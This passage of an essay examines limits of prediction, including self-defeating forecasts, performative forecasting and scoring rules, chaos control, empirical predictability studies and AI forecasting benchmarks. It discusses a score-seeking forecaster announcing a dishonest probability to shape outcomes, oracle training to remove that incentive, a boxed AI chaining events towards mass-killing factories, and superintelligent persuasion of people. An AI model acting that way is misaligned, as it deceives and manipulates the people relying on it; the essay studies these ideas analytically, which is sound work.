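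Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this argument assumes the predictor and the avoider both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. If the predictor can't finish, its failure doesn't matter, and if the avoider can't finish, it can't be sure of defeating the prediction. But suppose each has to run through the other's whole calculation and then take one more step. If the avoider can do 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, but then the avoider needs 1,002. They can't both finish, so the one who can calculate more has the advantage. For any given predictor, there could be an avoider powerful enough to escape it. It doesn't follow that any avoider could escape every possible predictor, because there could also be a predictor powerful enough to foresee that avoider's choice.

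This reply seems right, and it favours a superintelligence, which could calculate far more than any person who tried to duplicate its secret predictions. But Scriven's avoider could also let a quantum device choose at random. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, not even the demon could foresee that choice.

### Questions a predictor cannot answer about itself

Wolpert (2007) proves in *Physical limits of inference* that for every predictor there is some yes-or-no question about the world that it can't reliably answer, even if nothing is built to contradict its predictions. The proof also covers anything that observes or remembers. Wolpert treats all of these as devices that someone sets up with a question and that then give an answer.

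*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates this with Laplace. Suppose someone asks him at ten o'clock whether it will be true at noon that he was not thinking "yes" at eleven, and he has to settle on an answer by eleven. Either answer is wrong, because thinking "yes" at eleven makes the right answer "no", and thinking "no" makes it "yes".

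The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. It holds even in a universe with finitely many possible states, and for computers more powerful than any Turing machine. Adding a second demon to answer the questions Laplace's first demon can't wouldn't solve the problem, because the two together would form a larger device that also has a question it can't answer.

Wolpert's second theorem concerns two predictors, Bob and Alice, each of whom can be asked any question regardless of what the other is asked. Suppose Bob is asked whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice is asked whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. So in any group of independent predictors, at most one can be reliable about all the others.

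Wolpert says that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". The first theorem shows only that each predictor has at least one question it can't answer, and the example is a question about the predictor's own answer. A second predictor might answer that question easily. Neither theorem rules out a superintelligence predicting next month's weather or the result of a drug trial.

### Why the box does not refute determinism

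A predictor that knew the laws and the complete state of the world should apparently be able to say what the contrary box will do, but it can't. This might seem to show that determinism is false. Takács draws that conclusion and argues that determinism contradicts itself.

But laws can fix an outcome without allowing anyone inside the world to announce it correctly. Suppose the predictor says "green" and the box then flashes red, as its wiring requires. A demon outside the world could have foreseen both the prediction and the flash, and an onlooker who heard the prediction and kept quiet could have foreseen the flash. The predictor fails because the wiring makes the flash differ from whatever the predictor says. Scriven denied that his argument refuted determinism, if determinism means only that exact laws hold.

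Ismael argues that determinism doesn't imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. No matter how many facts a predictor collects, they fix tomorrow's events only if nothing else could interfere, and the predictor can never be sure that its collection is complete. Light that won't reach us until tomorrow, for example, can carry influences that nobody here can detect today.

This is a good reason not to expect a perfect predictor, but distant influences hardly matter to a box on a table. The problem with the box is that the prediction is one of the causes of the flash, which Ismael calls an interference effect. Astronomers can ignore the effect of their calculations on Jupiter's orbit, but Ismael points out that forecasters can't ignore their effect on elections or the stock market, where people use one another's predictions to decide what to do.

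### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster who can announce a probability has more options than one who must name a colour. Suppose a different box reads f, the announced probability of green, and flashes green with probability 1 − f. If the forecaster announces 0.9, the probability of green is 0.1. But if the forecaster announces 0.5, the probability is also 0.5, so the forecast is accurate.

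In general, let g(f) be the probability of an event once a forecaster has announced f. The announcement is accurate if

g(f) = f.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* that an accurate announcement exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed bounds. Suppose that announcing a probability f for an event makes its actual probability g(f). The difference g(f) − f can't be negative at f = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at f = 1, because no probability is above 1. If g has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some f from 0 to 1, and that f is an accurate forecast.

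Forecasters can't always find this point by repeatedly correcting their announcements. With the second box, correcting 0.9 gives 0.1, and correcting 0.1 gives 0.9 again, so the corrections never reach 0.5, which would have been accurate. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani answered a critic who thought their theorem required such corrections to converge.

If g has a jump, there may be no accurate announcement. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge when the radio says that a traffic jam is at least as likely as not. The probability of a jam is 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.2 if it is 0.5 or higher. Every forecast below 0.5 is therefore too low, and every other forecast is too high. The station's best announcement is 0.5, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the same as for forecasting a fair coin toss. A listener who hears the announcement and privately forecasts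 0.2 has a better expected score, 0.16. The station may know as much as the listener, but if it announced 0.2, drivers would return to the bridge and the probability of a jam would rise to 0.9.

Scriven thought that elections sometimes have such a jump. No published forecast of the winner can be right if, as soon as a candidate is forecast to win, enough of his supporters switch sides to make him lose. Scriven found a jump at 50% plausible because that is where the predicted winner changes.

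In a large crowd, people usually react at slightly different points, which smooths out the jump. If the probability of a jam fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.2 as the forecast rose from 0.49 to 0.51, a forecast of about 0.501 would be accurate. But a forecast of 0.49 would be badly wrong, so the station would have to know the drivers' reactions very precisely. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, similarly objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how strongly people will believe the forecast, so an accurate forecast may exist that no one can find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

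There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Depositors rush to withdraw their money if they expect others to do so. Suppose the probability of a run on a bank is 0.05 if the announced forecast is below 0.5, and 0.95 otherwise. Announcing either 0.05 or 0.95 would be accurate, and both would earn the same expected score. A superintelligence that everyone trusted would in effect choose whether the bank survived, and if it cared only about accuracy, it would have no reason to prefer either outcome.

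### Rewarding a forecaster who has influence

Machine learning researchers call a forecast performative if it can affect the outcome. The usual scoring rules don't work properly for such forecasts. The Brier score, for example, rewards honesty when the forecaster has no influence on the outcome, but a forecaster with influence can also improve the score by making the outcome more certain.

Suppose another bank is less fragile, and a forecast of f makes the probability of a run 0.2 + 0.5f. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, with an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead announces 0, the probability of a run falls to 0.2 and the expected score improves to 0.20, the best possible. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore announce 0 while believing the probability was 0.2.

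*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general. The announcement with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. For yes-or-no questions, the paper shows how to design scores that bring the best announcement arbitrarily close to an accurate one, provided the forecaster's influence is bounded. It also proves that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

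Another approach is to train the forecaster to treat the outcome's probability as given, so that it gets no credit for changing it. In the bank example, such a forecaster would start by announcing 0, see that the probability was then 0.2, announce 0.2, and continue through 0.3 and 0.35 towards 0.4. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study this idea for an "oracle", an AI system that only makes predictions. This training removes the incentive to distort the forecast, but where several forecasts would be accurate, as with the fragile bank, the oracle's announcement still helps determine what happens.

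### Why competition makes prices look random

Rival forecasters can make events harder to predict even if none of them publishes anything. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a regulator approves a new drug. If traders think approval is 60% likely, the contract will sell for about $60, ignoring interest and the cost of risk. If traders notice that the price always rises on Mondays, they will buy on Friday, the price will rise then instead, and the Monday pattern will disappear.

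The economist Paul Samuelson gave a general proof in 1965. Suppose each day's price equals the expected payoff, given everything traders know that day. Tomorrow's price will depend on tomorrow's news, but the average over all the news that might arrive is just today's expected payoff. Therefore

E[tomorrow's price | today's information] = today's price.

Traders can't expect to profit from the next price change, although they may know roughly how large it will be. For example, they might know that a trial report due on Thursday will move the price to either $80 or $40, with equal probability.

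A price can therefore look random even if ordinary causes determine whether the drug works and what the regulator decides. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", because people have an incentive to look for patterns and respond to them.

These price changes are random only relative to what the traders know. A superintelligence that could tell from published chemistry that the drug would work might buy at $60 and expect to receive $100. Its buying would push the price up, and the opportunity would end once the price reflected its forecast. After that, price changes would look random to the superintelligence too.

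Better forecasters would make prices move earlier, but not less. If the price starts at $60 and always equals the expected payoff, the squares of all its changes until the regulator's decision add up, on average, to

0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 60² = 2,400.

This total is the same whether the price moves in one jump or a thousand small steps. Better forecasters make the changes happen earlier, so the price spends more time close to the final payoff.

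Several superintelligences with the same information would compete away most of one another's profits. Some profit would probably remain if information were costly. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it.

A forecasting method can also fail because everyone uses it. In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar that is pleasant only if no more than 60 of the town's 100 music lovers turn up. If they all use the same method, all 100 will go when it predicts a quiet night and none will go when it predicts a crowd, so the prediction is wrong either way. Giving everyone the same better method wouldn't help unless it led different people to make different choices.

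### Steering instead of predicting

Someone who can't predict a coin toss can still put the coin down heads up. Critics made a similar point against Heninger, who had concluded from his idealised pinball table that an agent can't plan a consistently successful strategy if it can't predict what will happen. Expert players can keep a real ball in play for a very long time by catching it on the flippers. Someone who cared only about the score could guide the ball with a magnet or open the machine.

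Fast reactions can take the place of foresight. A robot built at the University of Tokyo wins at rock-paper-scissors by filming its opponent's hand and responding within milliseconds, so it needs no theory of what people will choose. An upside-down pendulum will stay up if its pivot vibrates quickly enough, without anyone measuring or predicting its motion.

Chaos can even help an agent who can intervene, because it magnifies small pushes as well as small errors. In the baker's transformation, where small gaps double at each step, moving a point by a thousandth of the square's width shifts its position ten steps later by about the whole width. An agent who knew the point's position precisely enough could send it almost anywhere with a push that small.

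Even an agent with poor instruments can keep such a point on a chosen path. A point that starts exactly one third of the way across the square alternates between there and two thirds. If it starts 0.001 of the width away from this path, the error doubles at each step and exceeds half the width after nine steps. Suppose the agent can measure the position to within 0.001 after every step and then push the point. Just before each push, the point is at most 0.002 from its path. A push of at most 0.003 brings it back to within 0.001, and the agent can repeat this forever without forecasting more than one step ahead.

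Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 how to control real chaotic systems in this way. A chaotic system typically has many paths that it would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed it. The controller waits until the system comes close to one of these paths, then keeps it on that path by slightly adjusting a setting, such as the strength of a magnetic field. The controller can work out the adjustments from a record of the system's behaviour, without knowing the equations. William Ditto and colleagues soon used the method on a metal ribbon that bent chaotically in a changing magnetic field.

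Critics also object that the argument from chaos proves too much, since people live among the same chaotic systems and still carry out long and difficult plans. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the regularities and points of control worth using, and nobody has done so.

### What steering requires

An agent can usually control a chaotic system only while it keeps adjusting it. If the agent stops pushing the point in the baker's transformation, the point can end up far from its path within nine steps. Similarly, AI Impacts says that people can influence the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would take new adjustments every day as new uncertainties grew.

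Heninger's argument is a serious objection to some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a long chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No AI, however intelligent, could plan such a chain in detail if it had no further contact with it, because at some point the outcome would depend on a chaotic process.

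It works less well against plans that avoid the need for prediction. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post replied that a sensible person would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on unpredictable things, rather than ask it to predict them. A builder who makes a bridge strong enough for any likely wind doesn't need to know when the wind will blow.

Other agents may also resist being steered. Another commenter pointed out that an opponent who can observe and react faster may cancel a push with much less intelligence than was needed to plan it. Opponents can also base their decisions on random numbers that the agent trying to steer them can't predict or influence.

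The two sides disagree more about persuasion. AI Impacts reports that chaos in networks of neurons typically magnifies errors in less than a second. Even an extremely accurate copy of a brain might therefore soon stop matching the original, and a superintelligence couldn't reliably choose its words by testing them on the copy. But human manipulators manage without a copy by watching how someone responds and adjusting what they say next, and a superintelligence could do the same. One commenter suggested that if its influence needed constant renewal, a nature retreat might be enough to clear the person's mind.

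An agent can avoid the need for contact by leaving behind something that keeps making corrections. A thermostat holds a room at the chosen temperature after the person who set it has gone, and an employee can pursue a goal through events the employer never foresaw. A long plan can therefore survive unpredictable events if someone or something at each stage can notice and correct problems.

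## How predictable human affairs have proved

An agent that can keep correcting its course needs less foresight, but it still helps to know how accurately anyone can forecast what people will do. Researchers have looked for the limit by applying many methods to large amounts of data and seeing where accuracy stops improving. If it stops well short of perfection, there are three possible explanations:

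- Missing data: facts that settle the outcome exist, but the forecasters don't have them.
- Weak models: the forecasters have the facts, but their methods don't extract the answer.
- Real chance: nothing that exists beforehand settles the outcome.

Several of these studies measure accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. Forecasting the average for everyone scores 0, and perfect forecasts score 1. For a forecaster who knows X, the highest possible R² is

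1 − E[Var(Y | X)] / Var(Y),

so it depends on the same error floor as the best expected Brier score.

### Football, baseball and films

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with very simple formulas. The formula for American football started with the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the home team's and the visitors' win rates over their last 16 games. If the home team had won 12 and the visitors 8, the formula gave the home team a probability of 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or 70.5%.

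Over more than 7,000 games, the Las Vegas market's forecast of the points difference had a typical error of 13.3 points. The formula's error was 13.7 points, only 3% larger, and a forecast that ignored which teams were playing had an error of 14.5. For forecasts of the winner, the market had a Brier score of about 0.21 and the formula about 0.22, while a forecast that always gave the home team a 58% chance of winning scored 0.24. In almost 20,000 baseball games, the market and a similar formula had the same error to two decimal places.

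The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a market that uses play money, predicted the opening-weekend takings of 97 films slightly better than a formula that used only the number of screens and the number of web searches for each film. The market was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9, and the formula by a factor of about 2.0. Assuming that every film would take the average amount gave a typical error of a factor of 6.7.

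These results make weak models a less likely explanation for the remaining error, at least in the sports markets, where anyone with a much better method could have made money until prices reflected it. Goel and colleagues also found that correcting the Las Vegas forecast for which teams were playing didn't improve it. But prices can't reflect facts that nobody has gathered or methods that nobody has invented, so the study doesn't show whether the remaining error comes from missing data or chance. The small gap between the market and the formula also doesn't show how far the market is from the best possible forecast.

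Sport may also be unusually hard to predict. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that leagues go to great lengths to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The formula's error was still only 0.3 points larger than the Las Vegas market's. Alexander's objection to the film result is stronger. A formula that includes the number of screens already distinguishes a blockbuster from a small independent film, so the market has less to add.

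*Corporate prediction markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2010) found that forecasts from markets run inside Google, Ford and a third firm had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than experts' forecasts. The film market's mean squared error was about 11% lower than the formula's.

### Children's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested many methods on the same data. The data came from a survey that followed children in 4,242 American families from birth to age 9, with 12,942 variables for each family. From this, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams were given the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

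The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average for everyone. The best entries did only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

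With so many teams, one researcher's poor choice of method can't explain the result. But all the teams trained on the same small sample, which had about six times as many variables as families. A pattern that depended on an unusual combination of circumstances might have appeared too rarely in the data for any method to find it.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for missing data. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best entry had predicted. They distinguish irreducible error, which comes from differences among children with the same survey answers, from "learning error", which comes from getting the average outcome for those children wrong.

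A boy given the pseudonym Charles went to school online and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term for which his grades were predicted, he worked in the basement and often played video games. He averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His mother then sent him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the survey conducted when she was 9, and she eventually dropped out of school.

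Lundberg and colleagues also found facts that the survey could have recorded but didn't, though they found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. These interviews are good evidence that missing data matter, but they can't show how much of the error the missing data cause, because people can usually find a story that explains an outcome once they know it. A better-informed predictor could still reduce the error. For example, someone who had seen Charles move to the basement could have lowered the forecast of his grades weeks before the end of term.

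The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* by using the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than an extremely simple one. An unlucky choice of outcomes is therefore unlikely to explain the poor predictions for the original six. Missing data or a shortage of cases still could, because Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only 2,121 of the families.

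### Messages on Twitter

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) reached a limit that a shortage of cases is much less likely to explain. They had 852 million tweets containing links, posted by 51 million users, and tried to predict how many times each would be retweeted. They used only facts available before the tweet appeared, since early retweets make the final number much easier to guess.

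The content of a tweet was almost useless for predicting its success. Even with data on how well the same link had done before, R² stayed below 0.05. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. The author's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data, and the other information then added almost nothing.

Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation comes from randomness in how messages spread. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because they may have added the wrong kind of information. For example, they had no record of what each follower was doing when the tweet appeared.

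They then built a simulated network of seven million users, in which each user who received a message passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They started a message from the same user 1,000 times to measure how much the results varied under identical starting conditions. If all messages were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew the starting conditions could reach an R² of 0.93. If contagiousness varied by 15% around its average, the limit fell to 0.60, probably because a few very contagious messages then produce large cascades, whose sizes vary most. Small mistakes in estimating how contagious a message was also lowered the limit.

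The simulation shows that good data about the author and the message may not be enough for accurate prediction. But the researchers built chance into the simulation, whereas real followers pass a message on, or don't, for reasons that may include whether they have a phone to hand. The limits of 0.93 and 0.60 therefore apply to a forecaster whose only knowledge of the followers is their average behaviour.

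### Looking further ahead

Forecasts of human affairs, like weather forecasts, generally get less accurate the further ahead they go. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Accuracy declines faster on some subjects than on others. In a later study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists did better than other forecasters on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders.

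Forecasters may reason worse about the distant future, so a decline like this doesn't have to mean that it is unsettled. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested how well nine AI models could forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, trade and fight. The models read a report on a game at turn 60 and answered questions about later turns. On yes-or-no questions, their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Chance can't explain a score worse than that, so at least some of the long-range error came from the models.

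Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that when models were asked for a range of possible values, such as the size of a treasury, more capable ones tended to do better 30 turns ahead but worse 210 turns ahead. The better models detected accelerating growth and projected it too far, so their forecasts were further off when the growth ended. The same happened with measles epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. One model's answer included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilise Brazilian prices, but its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

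The pattern reversed when the underlying growth was linear, even if it ended in the same kind of crash. More capable models also did better on Freeciv's yes-or-no questions. They struggled with one kind of long-range forecast, which better judgement could improve without new data.

### Why a plateau is evidence but not proof

The error floor can be no higher than the error in the best forecasts so far, but we don't know how much lower it might be. The best comparable R² for Twitter was once about 0.34, from forecasts that were well calibrated. Martin and colleagues still raised it to 0.48 by using more information about authors and their past tweets.

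Predictive accuracy can plateau even when nothing is random, as it would with a secure pseudorandom generator. Human affairs may also contain patterns that the usual methods all miss, even though no designer hid them.

A plateau is stronger evidence that no useful pattern remains to be found when the methods that reached it are very different from each other. Suppose such a pattern exists, and each of ten methods has a 30% chance of finding it. If the methods fail independently, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so their failure is strong evidence that the pattern doesn't exist. If they share the same blind spots and always succeed or fail together, the probability is 70%, and ten failures are no stronger evidence than one.

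The Fragile Families teams used varied techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely helped. The teams may have found nearly everything that could be predicted from the survey, or they may all have missed the same things. Their failure is fairly strong evidence that predictions from the same data can't easily be improved, but much weaker evidence about what someone could predict with different data.

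### Running the same world many times

Another way to find the floor is to start the same world repeatedly and see how much the outcomes differ. In 2006, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published such an experiment, known as Music Lab. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of eight "worlds" or to a comparison group. People in the eight worlds could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, while the comparison group saw no counts.

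All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but they produced different hits. Songs popular with the separate group rarely did badly, and its least popular songs rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly. When the researchers made the download counts more prominent, success became harder to predict.

Unlike the other studies, this design can rule out poor data or a poor model as the explanation for failed predictions. Anyone predicting success from the songs alone would have to make the same forecast for a song in every world, however good their data and model were. If a song reached the top ten in four of the eight worlds, no such forecast could have an average Brier score below 0.25.

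Computer games let researchers match starting conditions more closely. As Astral Codex Ten notes in another post, researchers can replay a game of Freeciv as often as they like and observe the whole distribution of outcomes. They can also load a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Lee and colleagues changed saved games in this way, for instance by adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury. But they scored each forecast against a single continuation, and left repeated runs from the same start for future work.

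A different team, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), has since done it in *CivWorldBench*. They continued each of 92 saved positions from Freeciv games eight times with new random numbers. They scored forecasts of quantities such as population and military strength on a scale where extending the recent trend earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. They estimate that a forecaster who knew the rules and the complete state of the game, but not the random numbers to come, would score about 0.68. The best of the eleven AI models in their main comparison scored 0.37.

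That model therefore still had 63% of the error of the simple trend. About half of this, or 32% of the trend's error, came from the random numbers. The other half came from missing data and weak models, and further tests give some idea of each:

- Weak models: GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.27 by itself. With a manual on how the game works, and tools for calculation, it scored 0.37 from the same observations.
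- Missing data: Kimi K3 scored 0.34 when it received reports on every civilisation, and 0.22 when it saw only what one civilisation could see. The second set of questions covered fewer civilisations, so the comparison is only approximate.

These proportions belong to Freeciv and can't be carried over to human societies, whose members are far more complicated than the game's computer players.

### What the spread says about chance

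The spread among Freeciv replays only looks random, because the game takes its random numbers from a computer routine. Li and colleagues checked that an unedited game ran the same way when they reloaded it with the same settings. Anyone who knew the full state of the routine could therefore predict which of the possible futures would occur.

Even a trivial change to the start of a game can lead to a range of outcomes. As a control, Li and colleagues made edits that should hardly have mattered, such as raising a civilisation's aggression by 3 points instead of 90. More than half of the later measurements stayed exactly the same. But some edits changed the order in which the game used its random numbers, and the games diverged. The average difference was nearly half as large as with entirely new random numbers, though the two averages cover different sets of games.

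The eight worlds of Music Lab differed from the start, because each had different visitors, who arrived in a different order. The variation in songs' popularity across the worlds measures the minimum error for a forecaster who knows only what the worlds had in common, such as the songs, the website and the kind of people who visited it. Someone who also knew each visitor's taste and time of arrival might have predicted the hits in a particular world. Wide variation is therefore compatible with determinism, and shows only that the shared facts aren't enough to predict the outcome. Narrow variation is more informative, because it shows that they are enough, despite all the differences in detail.

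Experimenters could learn more about chance by making the starting conditions more and more alike and checking whether the spread of outcomes kept shrinking. But limited precision would keep the test from being conclusive, as with Winnie's finer observations of the baker's transformation. The test soon becomes impossible with people. Even if the same listeners returned to Music Lab in the same order, they would already have heard the songs.

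## Whether AI can forecast far better than the best people

Researchers can replay a game of Freeciv to estimate the lowest error any forecaster could achieve, but history runs only once, so nobody can directly measure how close the best human forecasters are to that limit for real events. AI offers an indirect test, because a system that reads far more than people do, and eventually reasons better, should forecast much better than they do if there is room to improve, and should stall near their level if there isn't.

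In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would stall. Daniel Reeves, one of the researchers behind the 2010 comparison of betting markets with simple formulas, expects the same. Scott Alexander disagreed in August 2026, giving odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best people.

### The case that people are near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that people's handicaps against machines, such as slowness, matter in chess but not in most real tasks. They expect forecasting to have a high irreducible error, "due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon",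 and think people are already close to that limit.

The prediction doesn't depend on real chance, although the word "stochasticity" suggests it. Even in a deterministic world, people could be near the limit of forecasting if the facts that will settle an election are in millions of voters' heads, where no forecaster can get at them. The argument's weakness is that the essay doesn't estimate this limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration (for example, giving an 80% chance to events that happen 70% of the time). Both sides could therefore claim a small AI lead as support.

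Reeves relies on the finding that markets barely beat simple formulas at forecasting sports and films. Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that geopolitics is different. In the sports data, markets had a Brier score about 0.04 better than someone who always says 50%, while professional forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus are 0.13 better. But any sensible person could do much better than always saying 50% on a set of questions that includes whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The larger gap means that geopolitical questions are easier than football, but it doesn't measure how much of the professionals' remaining error of 0.12 anyone could remove.

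Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises an argument, made by Anderson in 2010 and Lawrence in 2016, that more intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point. They argued that possibilities multiply so fast that considering them takes exponentially more resources, and that errors in the data and the model build up over time. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that their existence doesn't show that people are anywhere near them.

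Research on expertise gives this reply some support. Sotala cites a 1992 review by Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those that perform badly. Shanteau attributed the difference partly to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an analyst of wars and coups gets little such practice. Poor political forecasts may therefore come from too little practice as well as from chance.

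AI systems can get that practice. According to the Hindustan Times, developers give a system a snapshot of old data, let it forecast an event that has since happened, change its instructions and run it again as often as they like. People can't do this because they can't forget the result. AI would have this advantage even if it were no faster than people, but it would help only if there are patterns left to learn.

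### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander tries to estimate the highest score any forecaster could reach. He uses a scale based on Metaculus results, on which saying 50% to everything scores −20, an average person 0, the best AI systems about 30 and professional forecasters about 35. A perfect forecaster would score 100. Samotsvety, a team of unusually successful forecasters, scores somewhere between 40 and 50. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors:

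- **Markets, 56:** AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on Reeves's formulas.
- **Samotsvety, 65:** AI improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals.
- **Chess, 85:** the best forecasters are as far from perfect as the best chess players are. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back in front. The machines can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this to three pawns, or about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He treats that as three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

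From these scores, he also calculates that if a prediction market stands at 50% on an event that then happens, the three ideal AIs would on average have given the event 54%, 56% and 62%.

Gains of 4 to 12 points look small, but they are averages over cases in which the AI moved the right way and cases in which it moved the wrong way. Suppose the market and the AI are both well calibrated, and the AI says 0.5 + d on half of these questions and 0.5 − d on the rest. Among the events that happen, its average forecast is

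(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d².

Suppose the market puts the probability of each event at 50%, and a well-calibrated AI's forecasts differ from that by d. For the AI to give the actual outcome an average probability of 54%, d must be about 0.14, so its forecasts would be 64% or 36%. Its expected Brier score would be 0.25 − d², or about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the market.

| Anchor | Score | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts that give this average | Expected Brier score |
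|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market alone | – | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

Someone deciding whether to insure against a war would care a great deal about the difference between 36% and 64%.

The scores are less certain. Reeves's markets cut the typical error by 3% to 6%, which cuts the squared error by 6% to 12%. That would lower the professionals' Brier score of about 0.12 by 0.007 to 0.014. Going from 35 to a perfect 100 removes the whole 0.12, so if each point represents about the same improvement, the markets add only 4 to 8 points, for a score of around 40 rather than 56. The figure of 54% fits Reeves's result better, since going from 0.25 to 0.23 cuts the squared error by 8%.

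The Samotsvety anchor depends on the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement. If Samotsvety scores 50, another step of 15 points leads to 65, but if it scores 40, as one of his reviewers suggested, the step is 5 points and leads only to 45. The chess anchor uses the same gap, so the lower score would reduce it to between 50 and 55. Chess is also a doubtful comparison because it has no dice and both players see the whole board. Any gap between people and perfect play therefore comes from reasoning, whereas some of the error in a political forecast comes from facts nobody has.

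Alexander warns that he guessed some of the reference points using rough arithmetic, with increasing help from AI. A more basic problem is that the reference points for markets and Samotsvety measure one past improvement, and the next could be smaller or there could be several more. These reference points help show what a moderate improvement would look like, but they are poor evidence for where improvement would stop.

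### How AI caught up

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the human crowd but were well behind superforecasters. That autumn, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported two guesses about when AI would match top forecasters. The election forecaster Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

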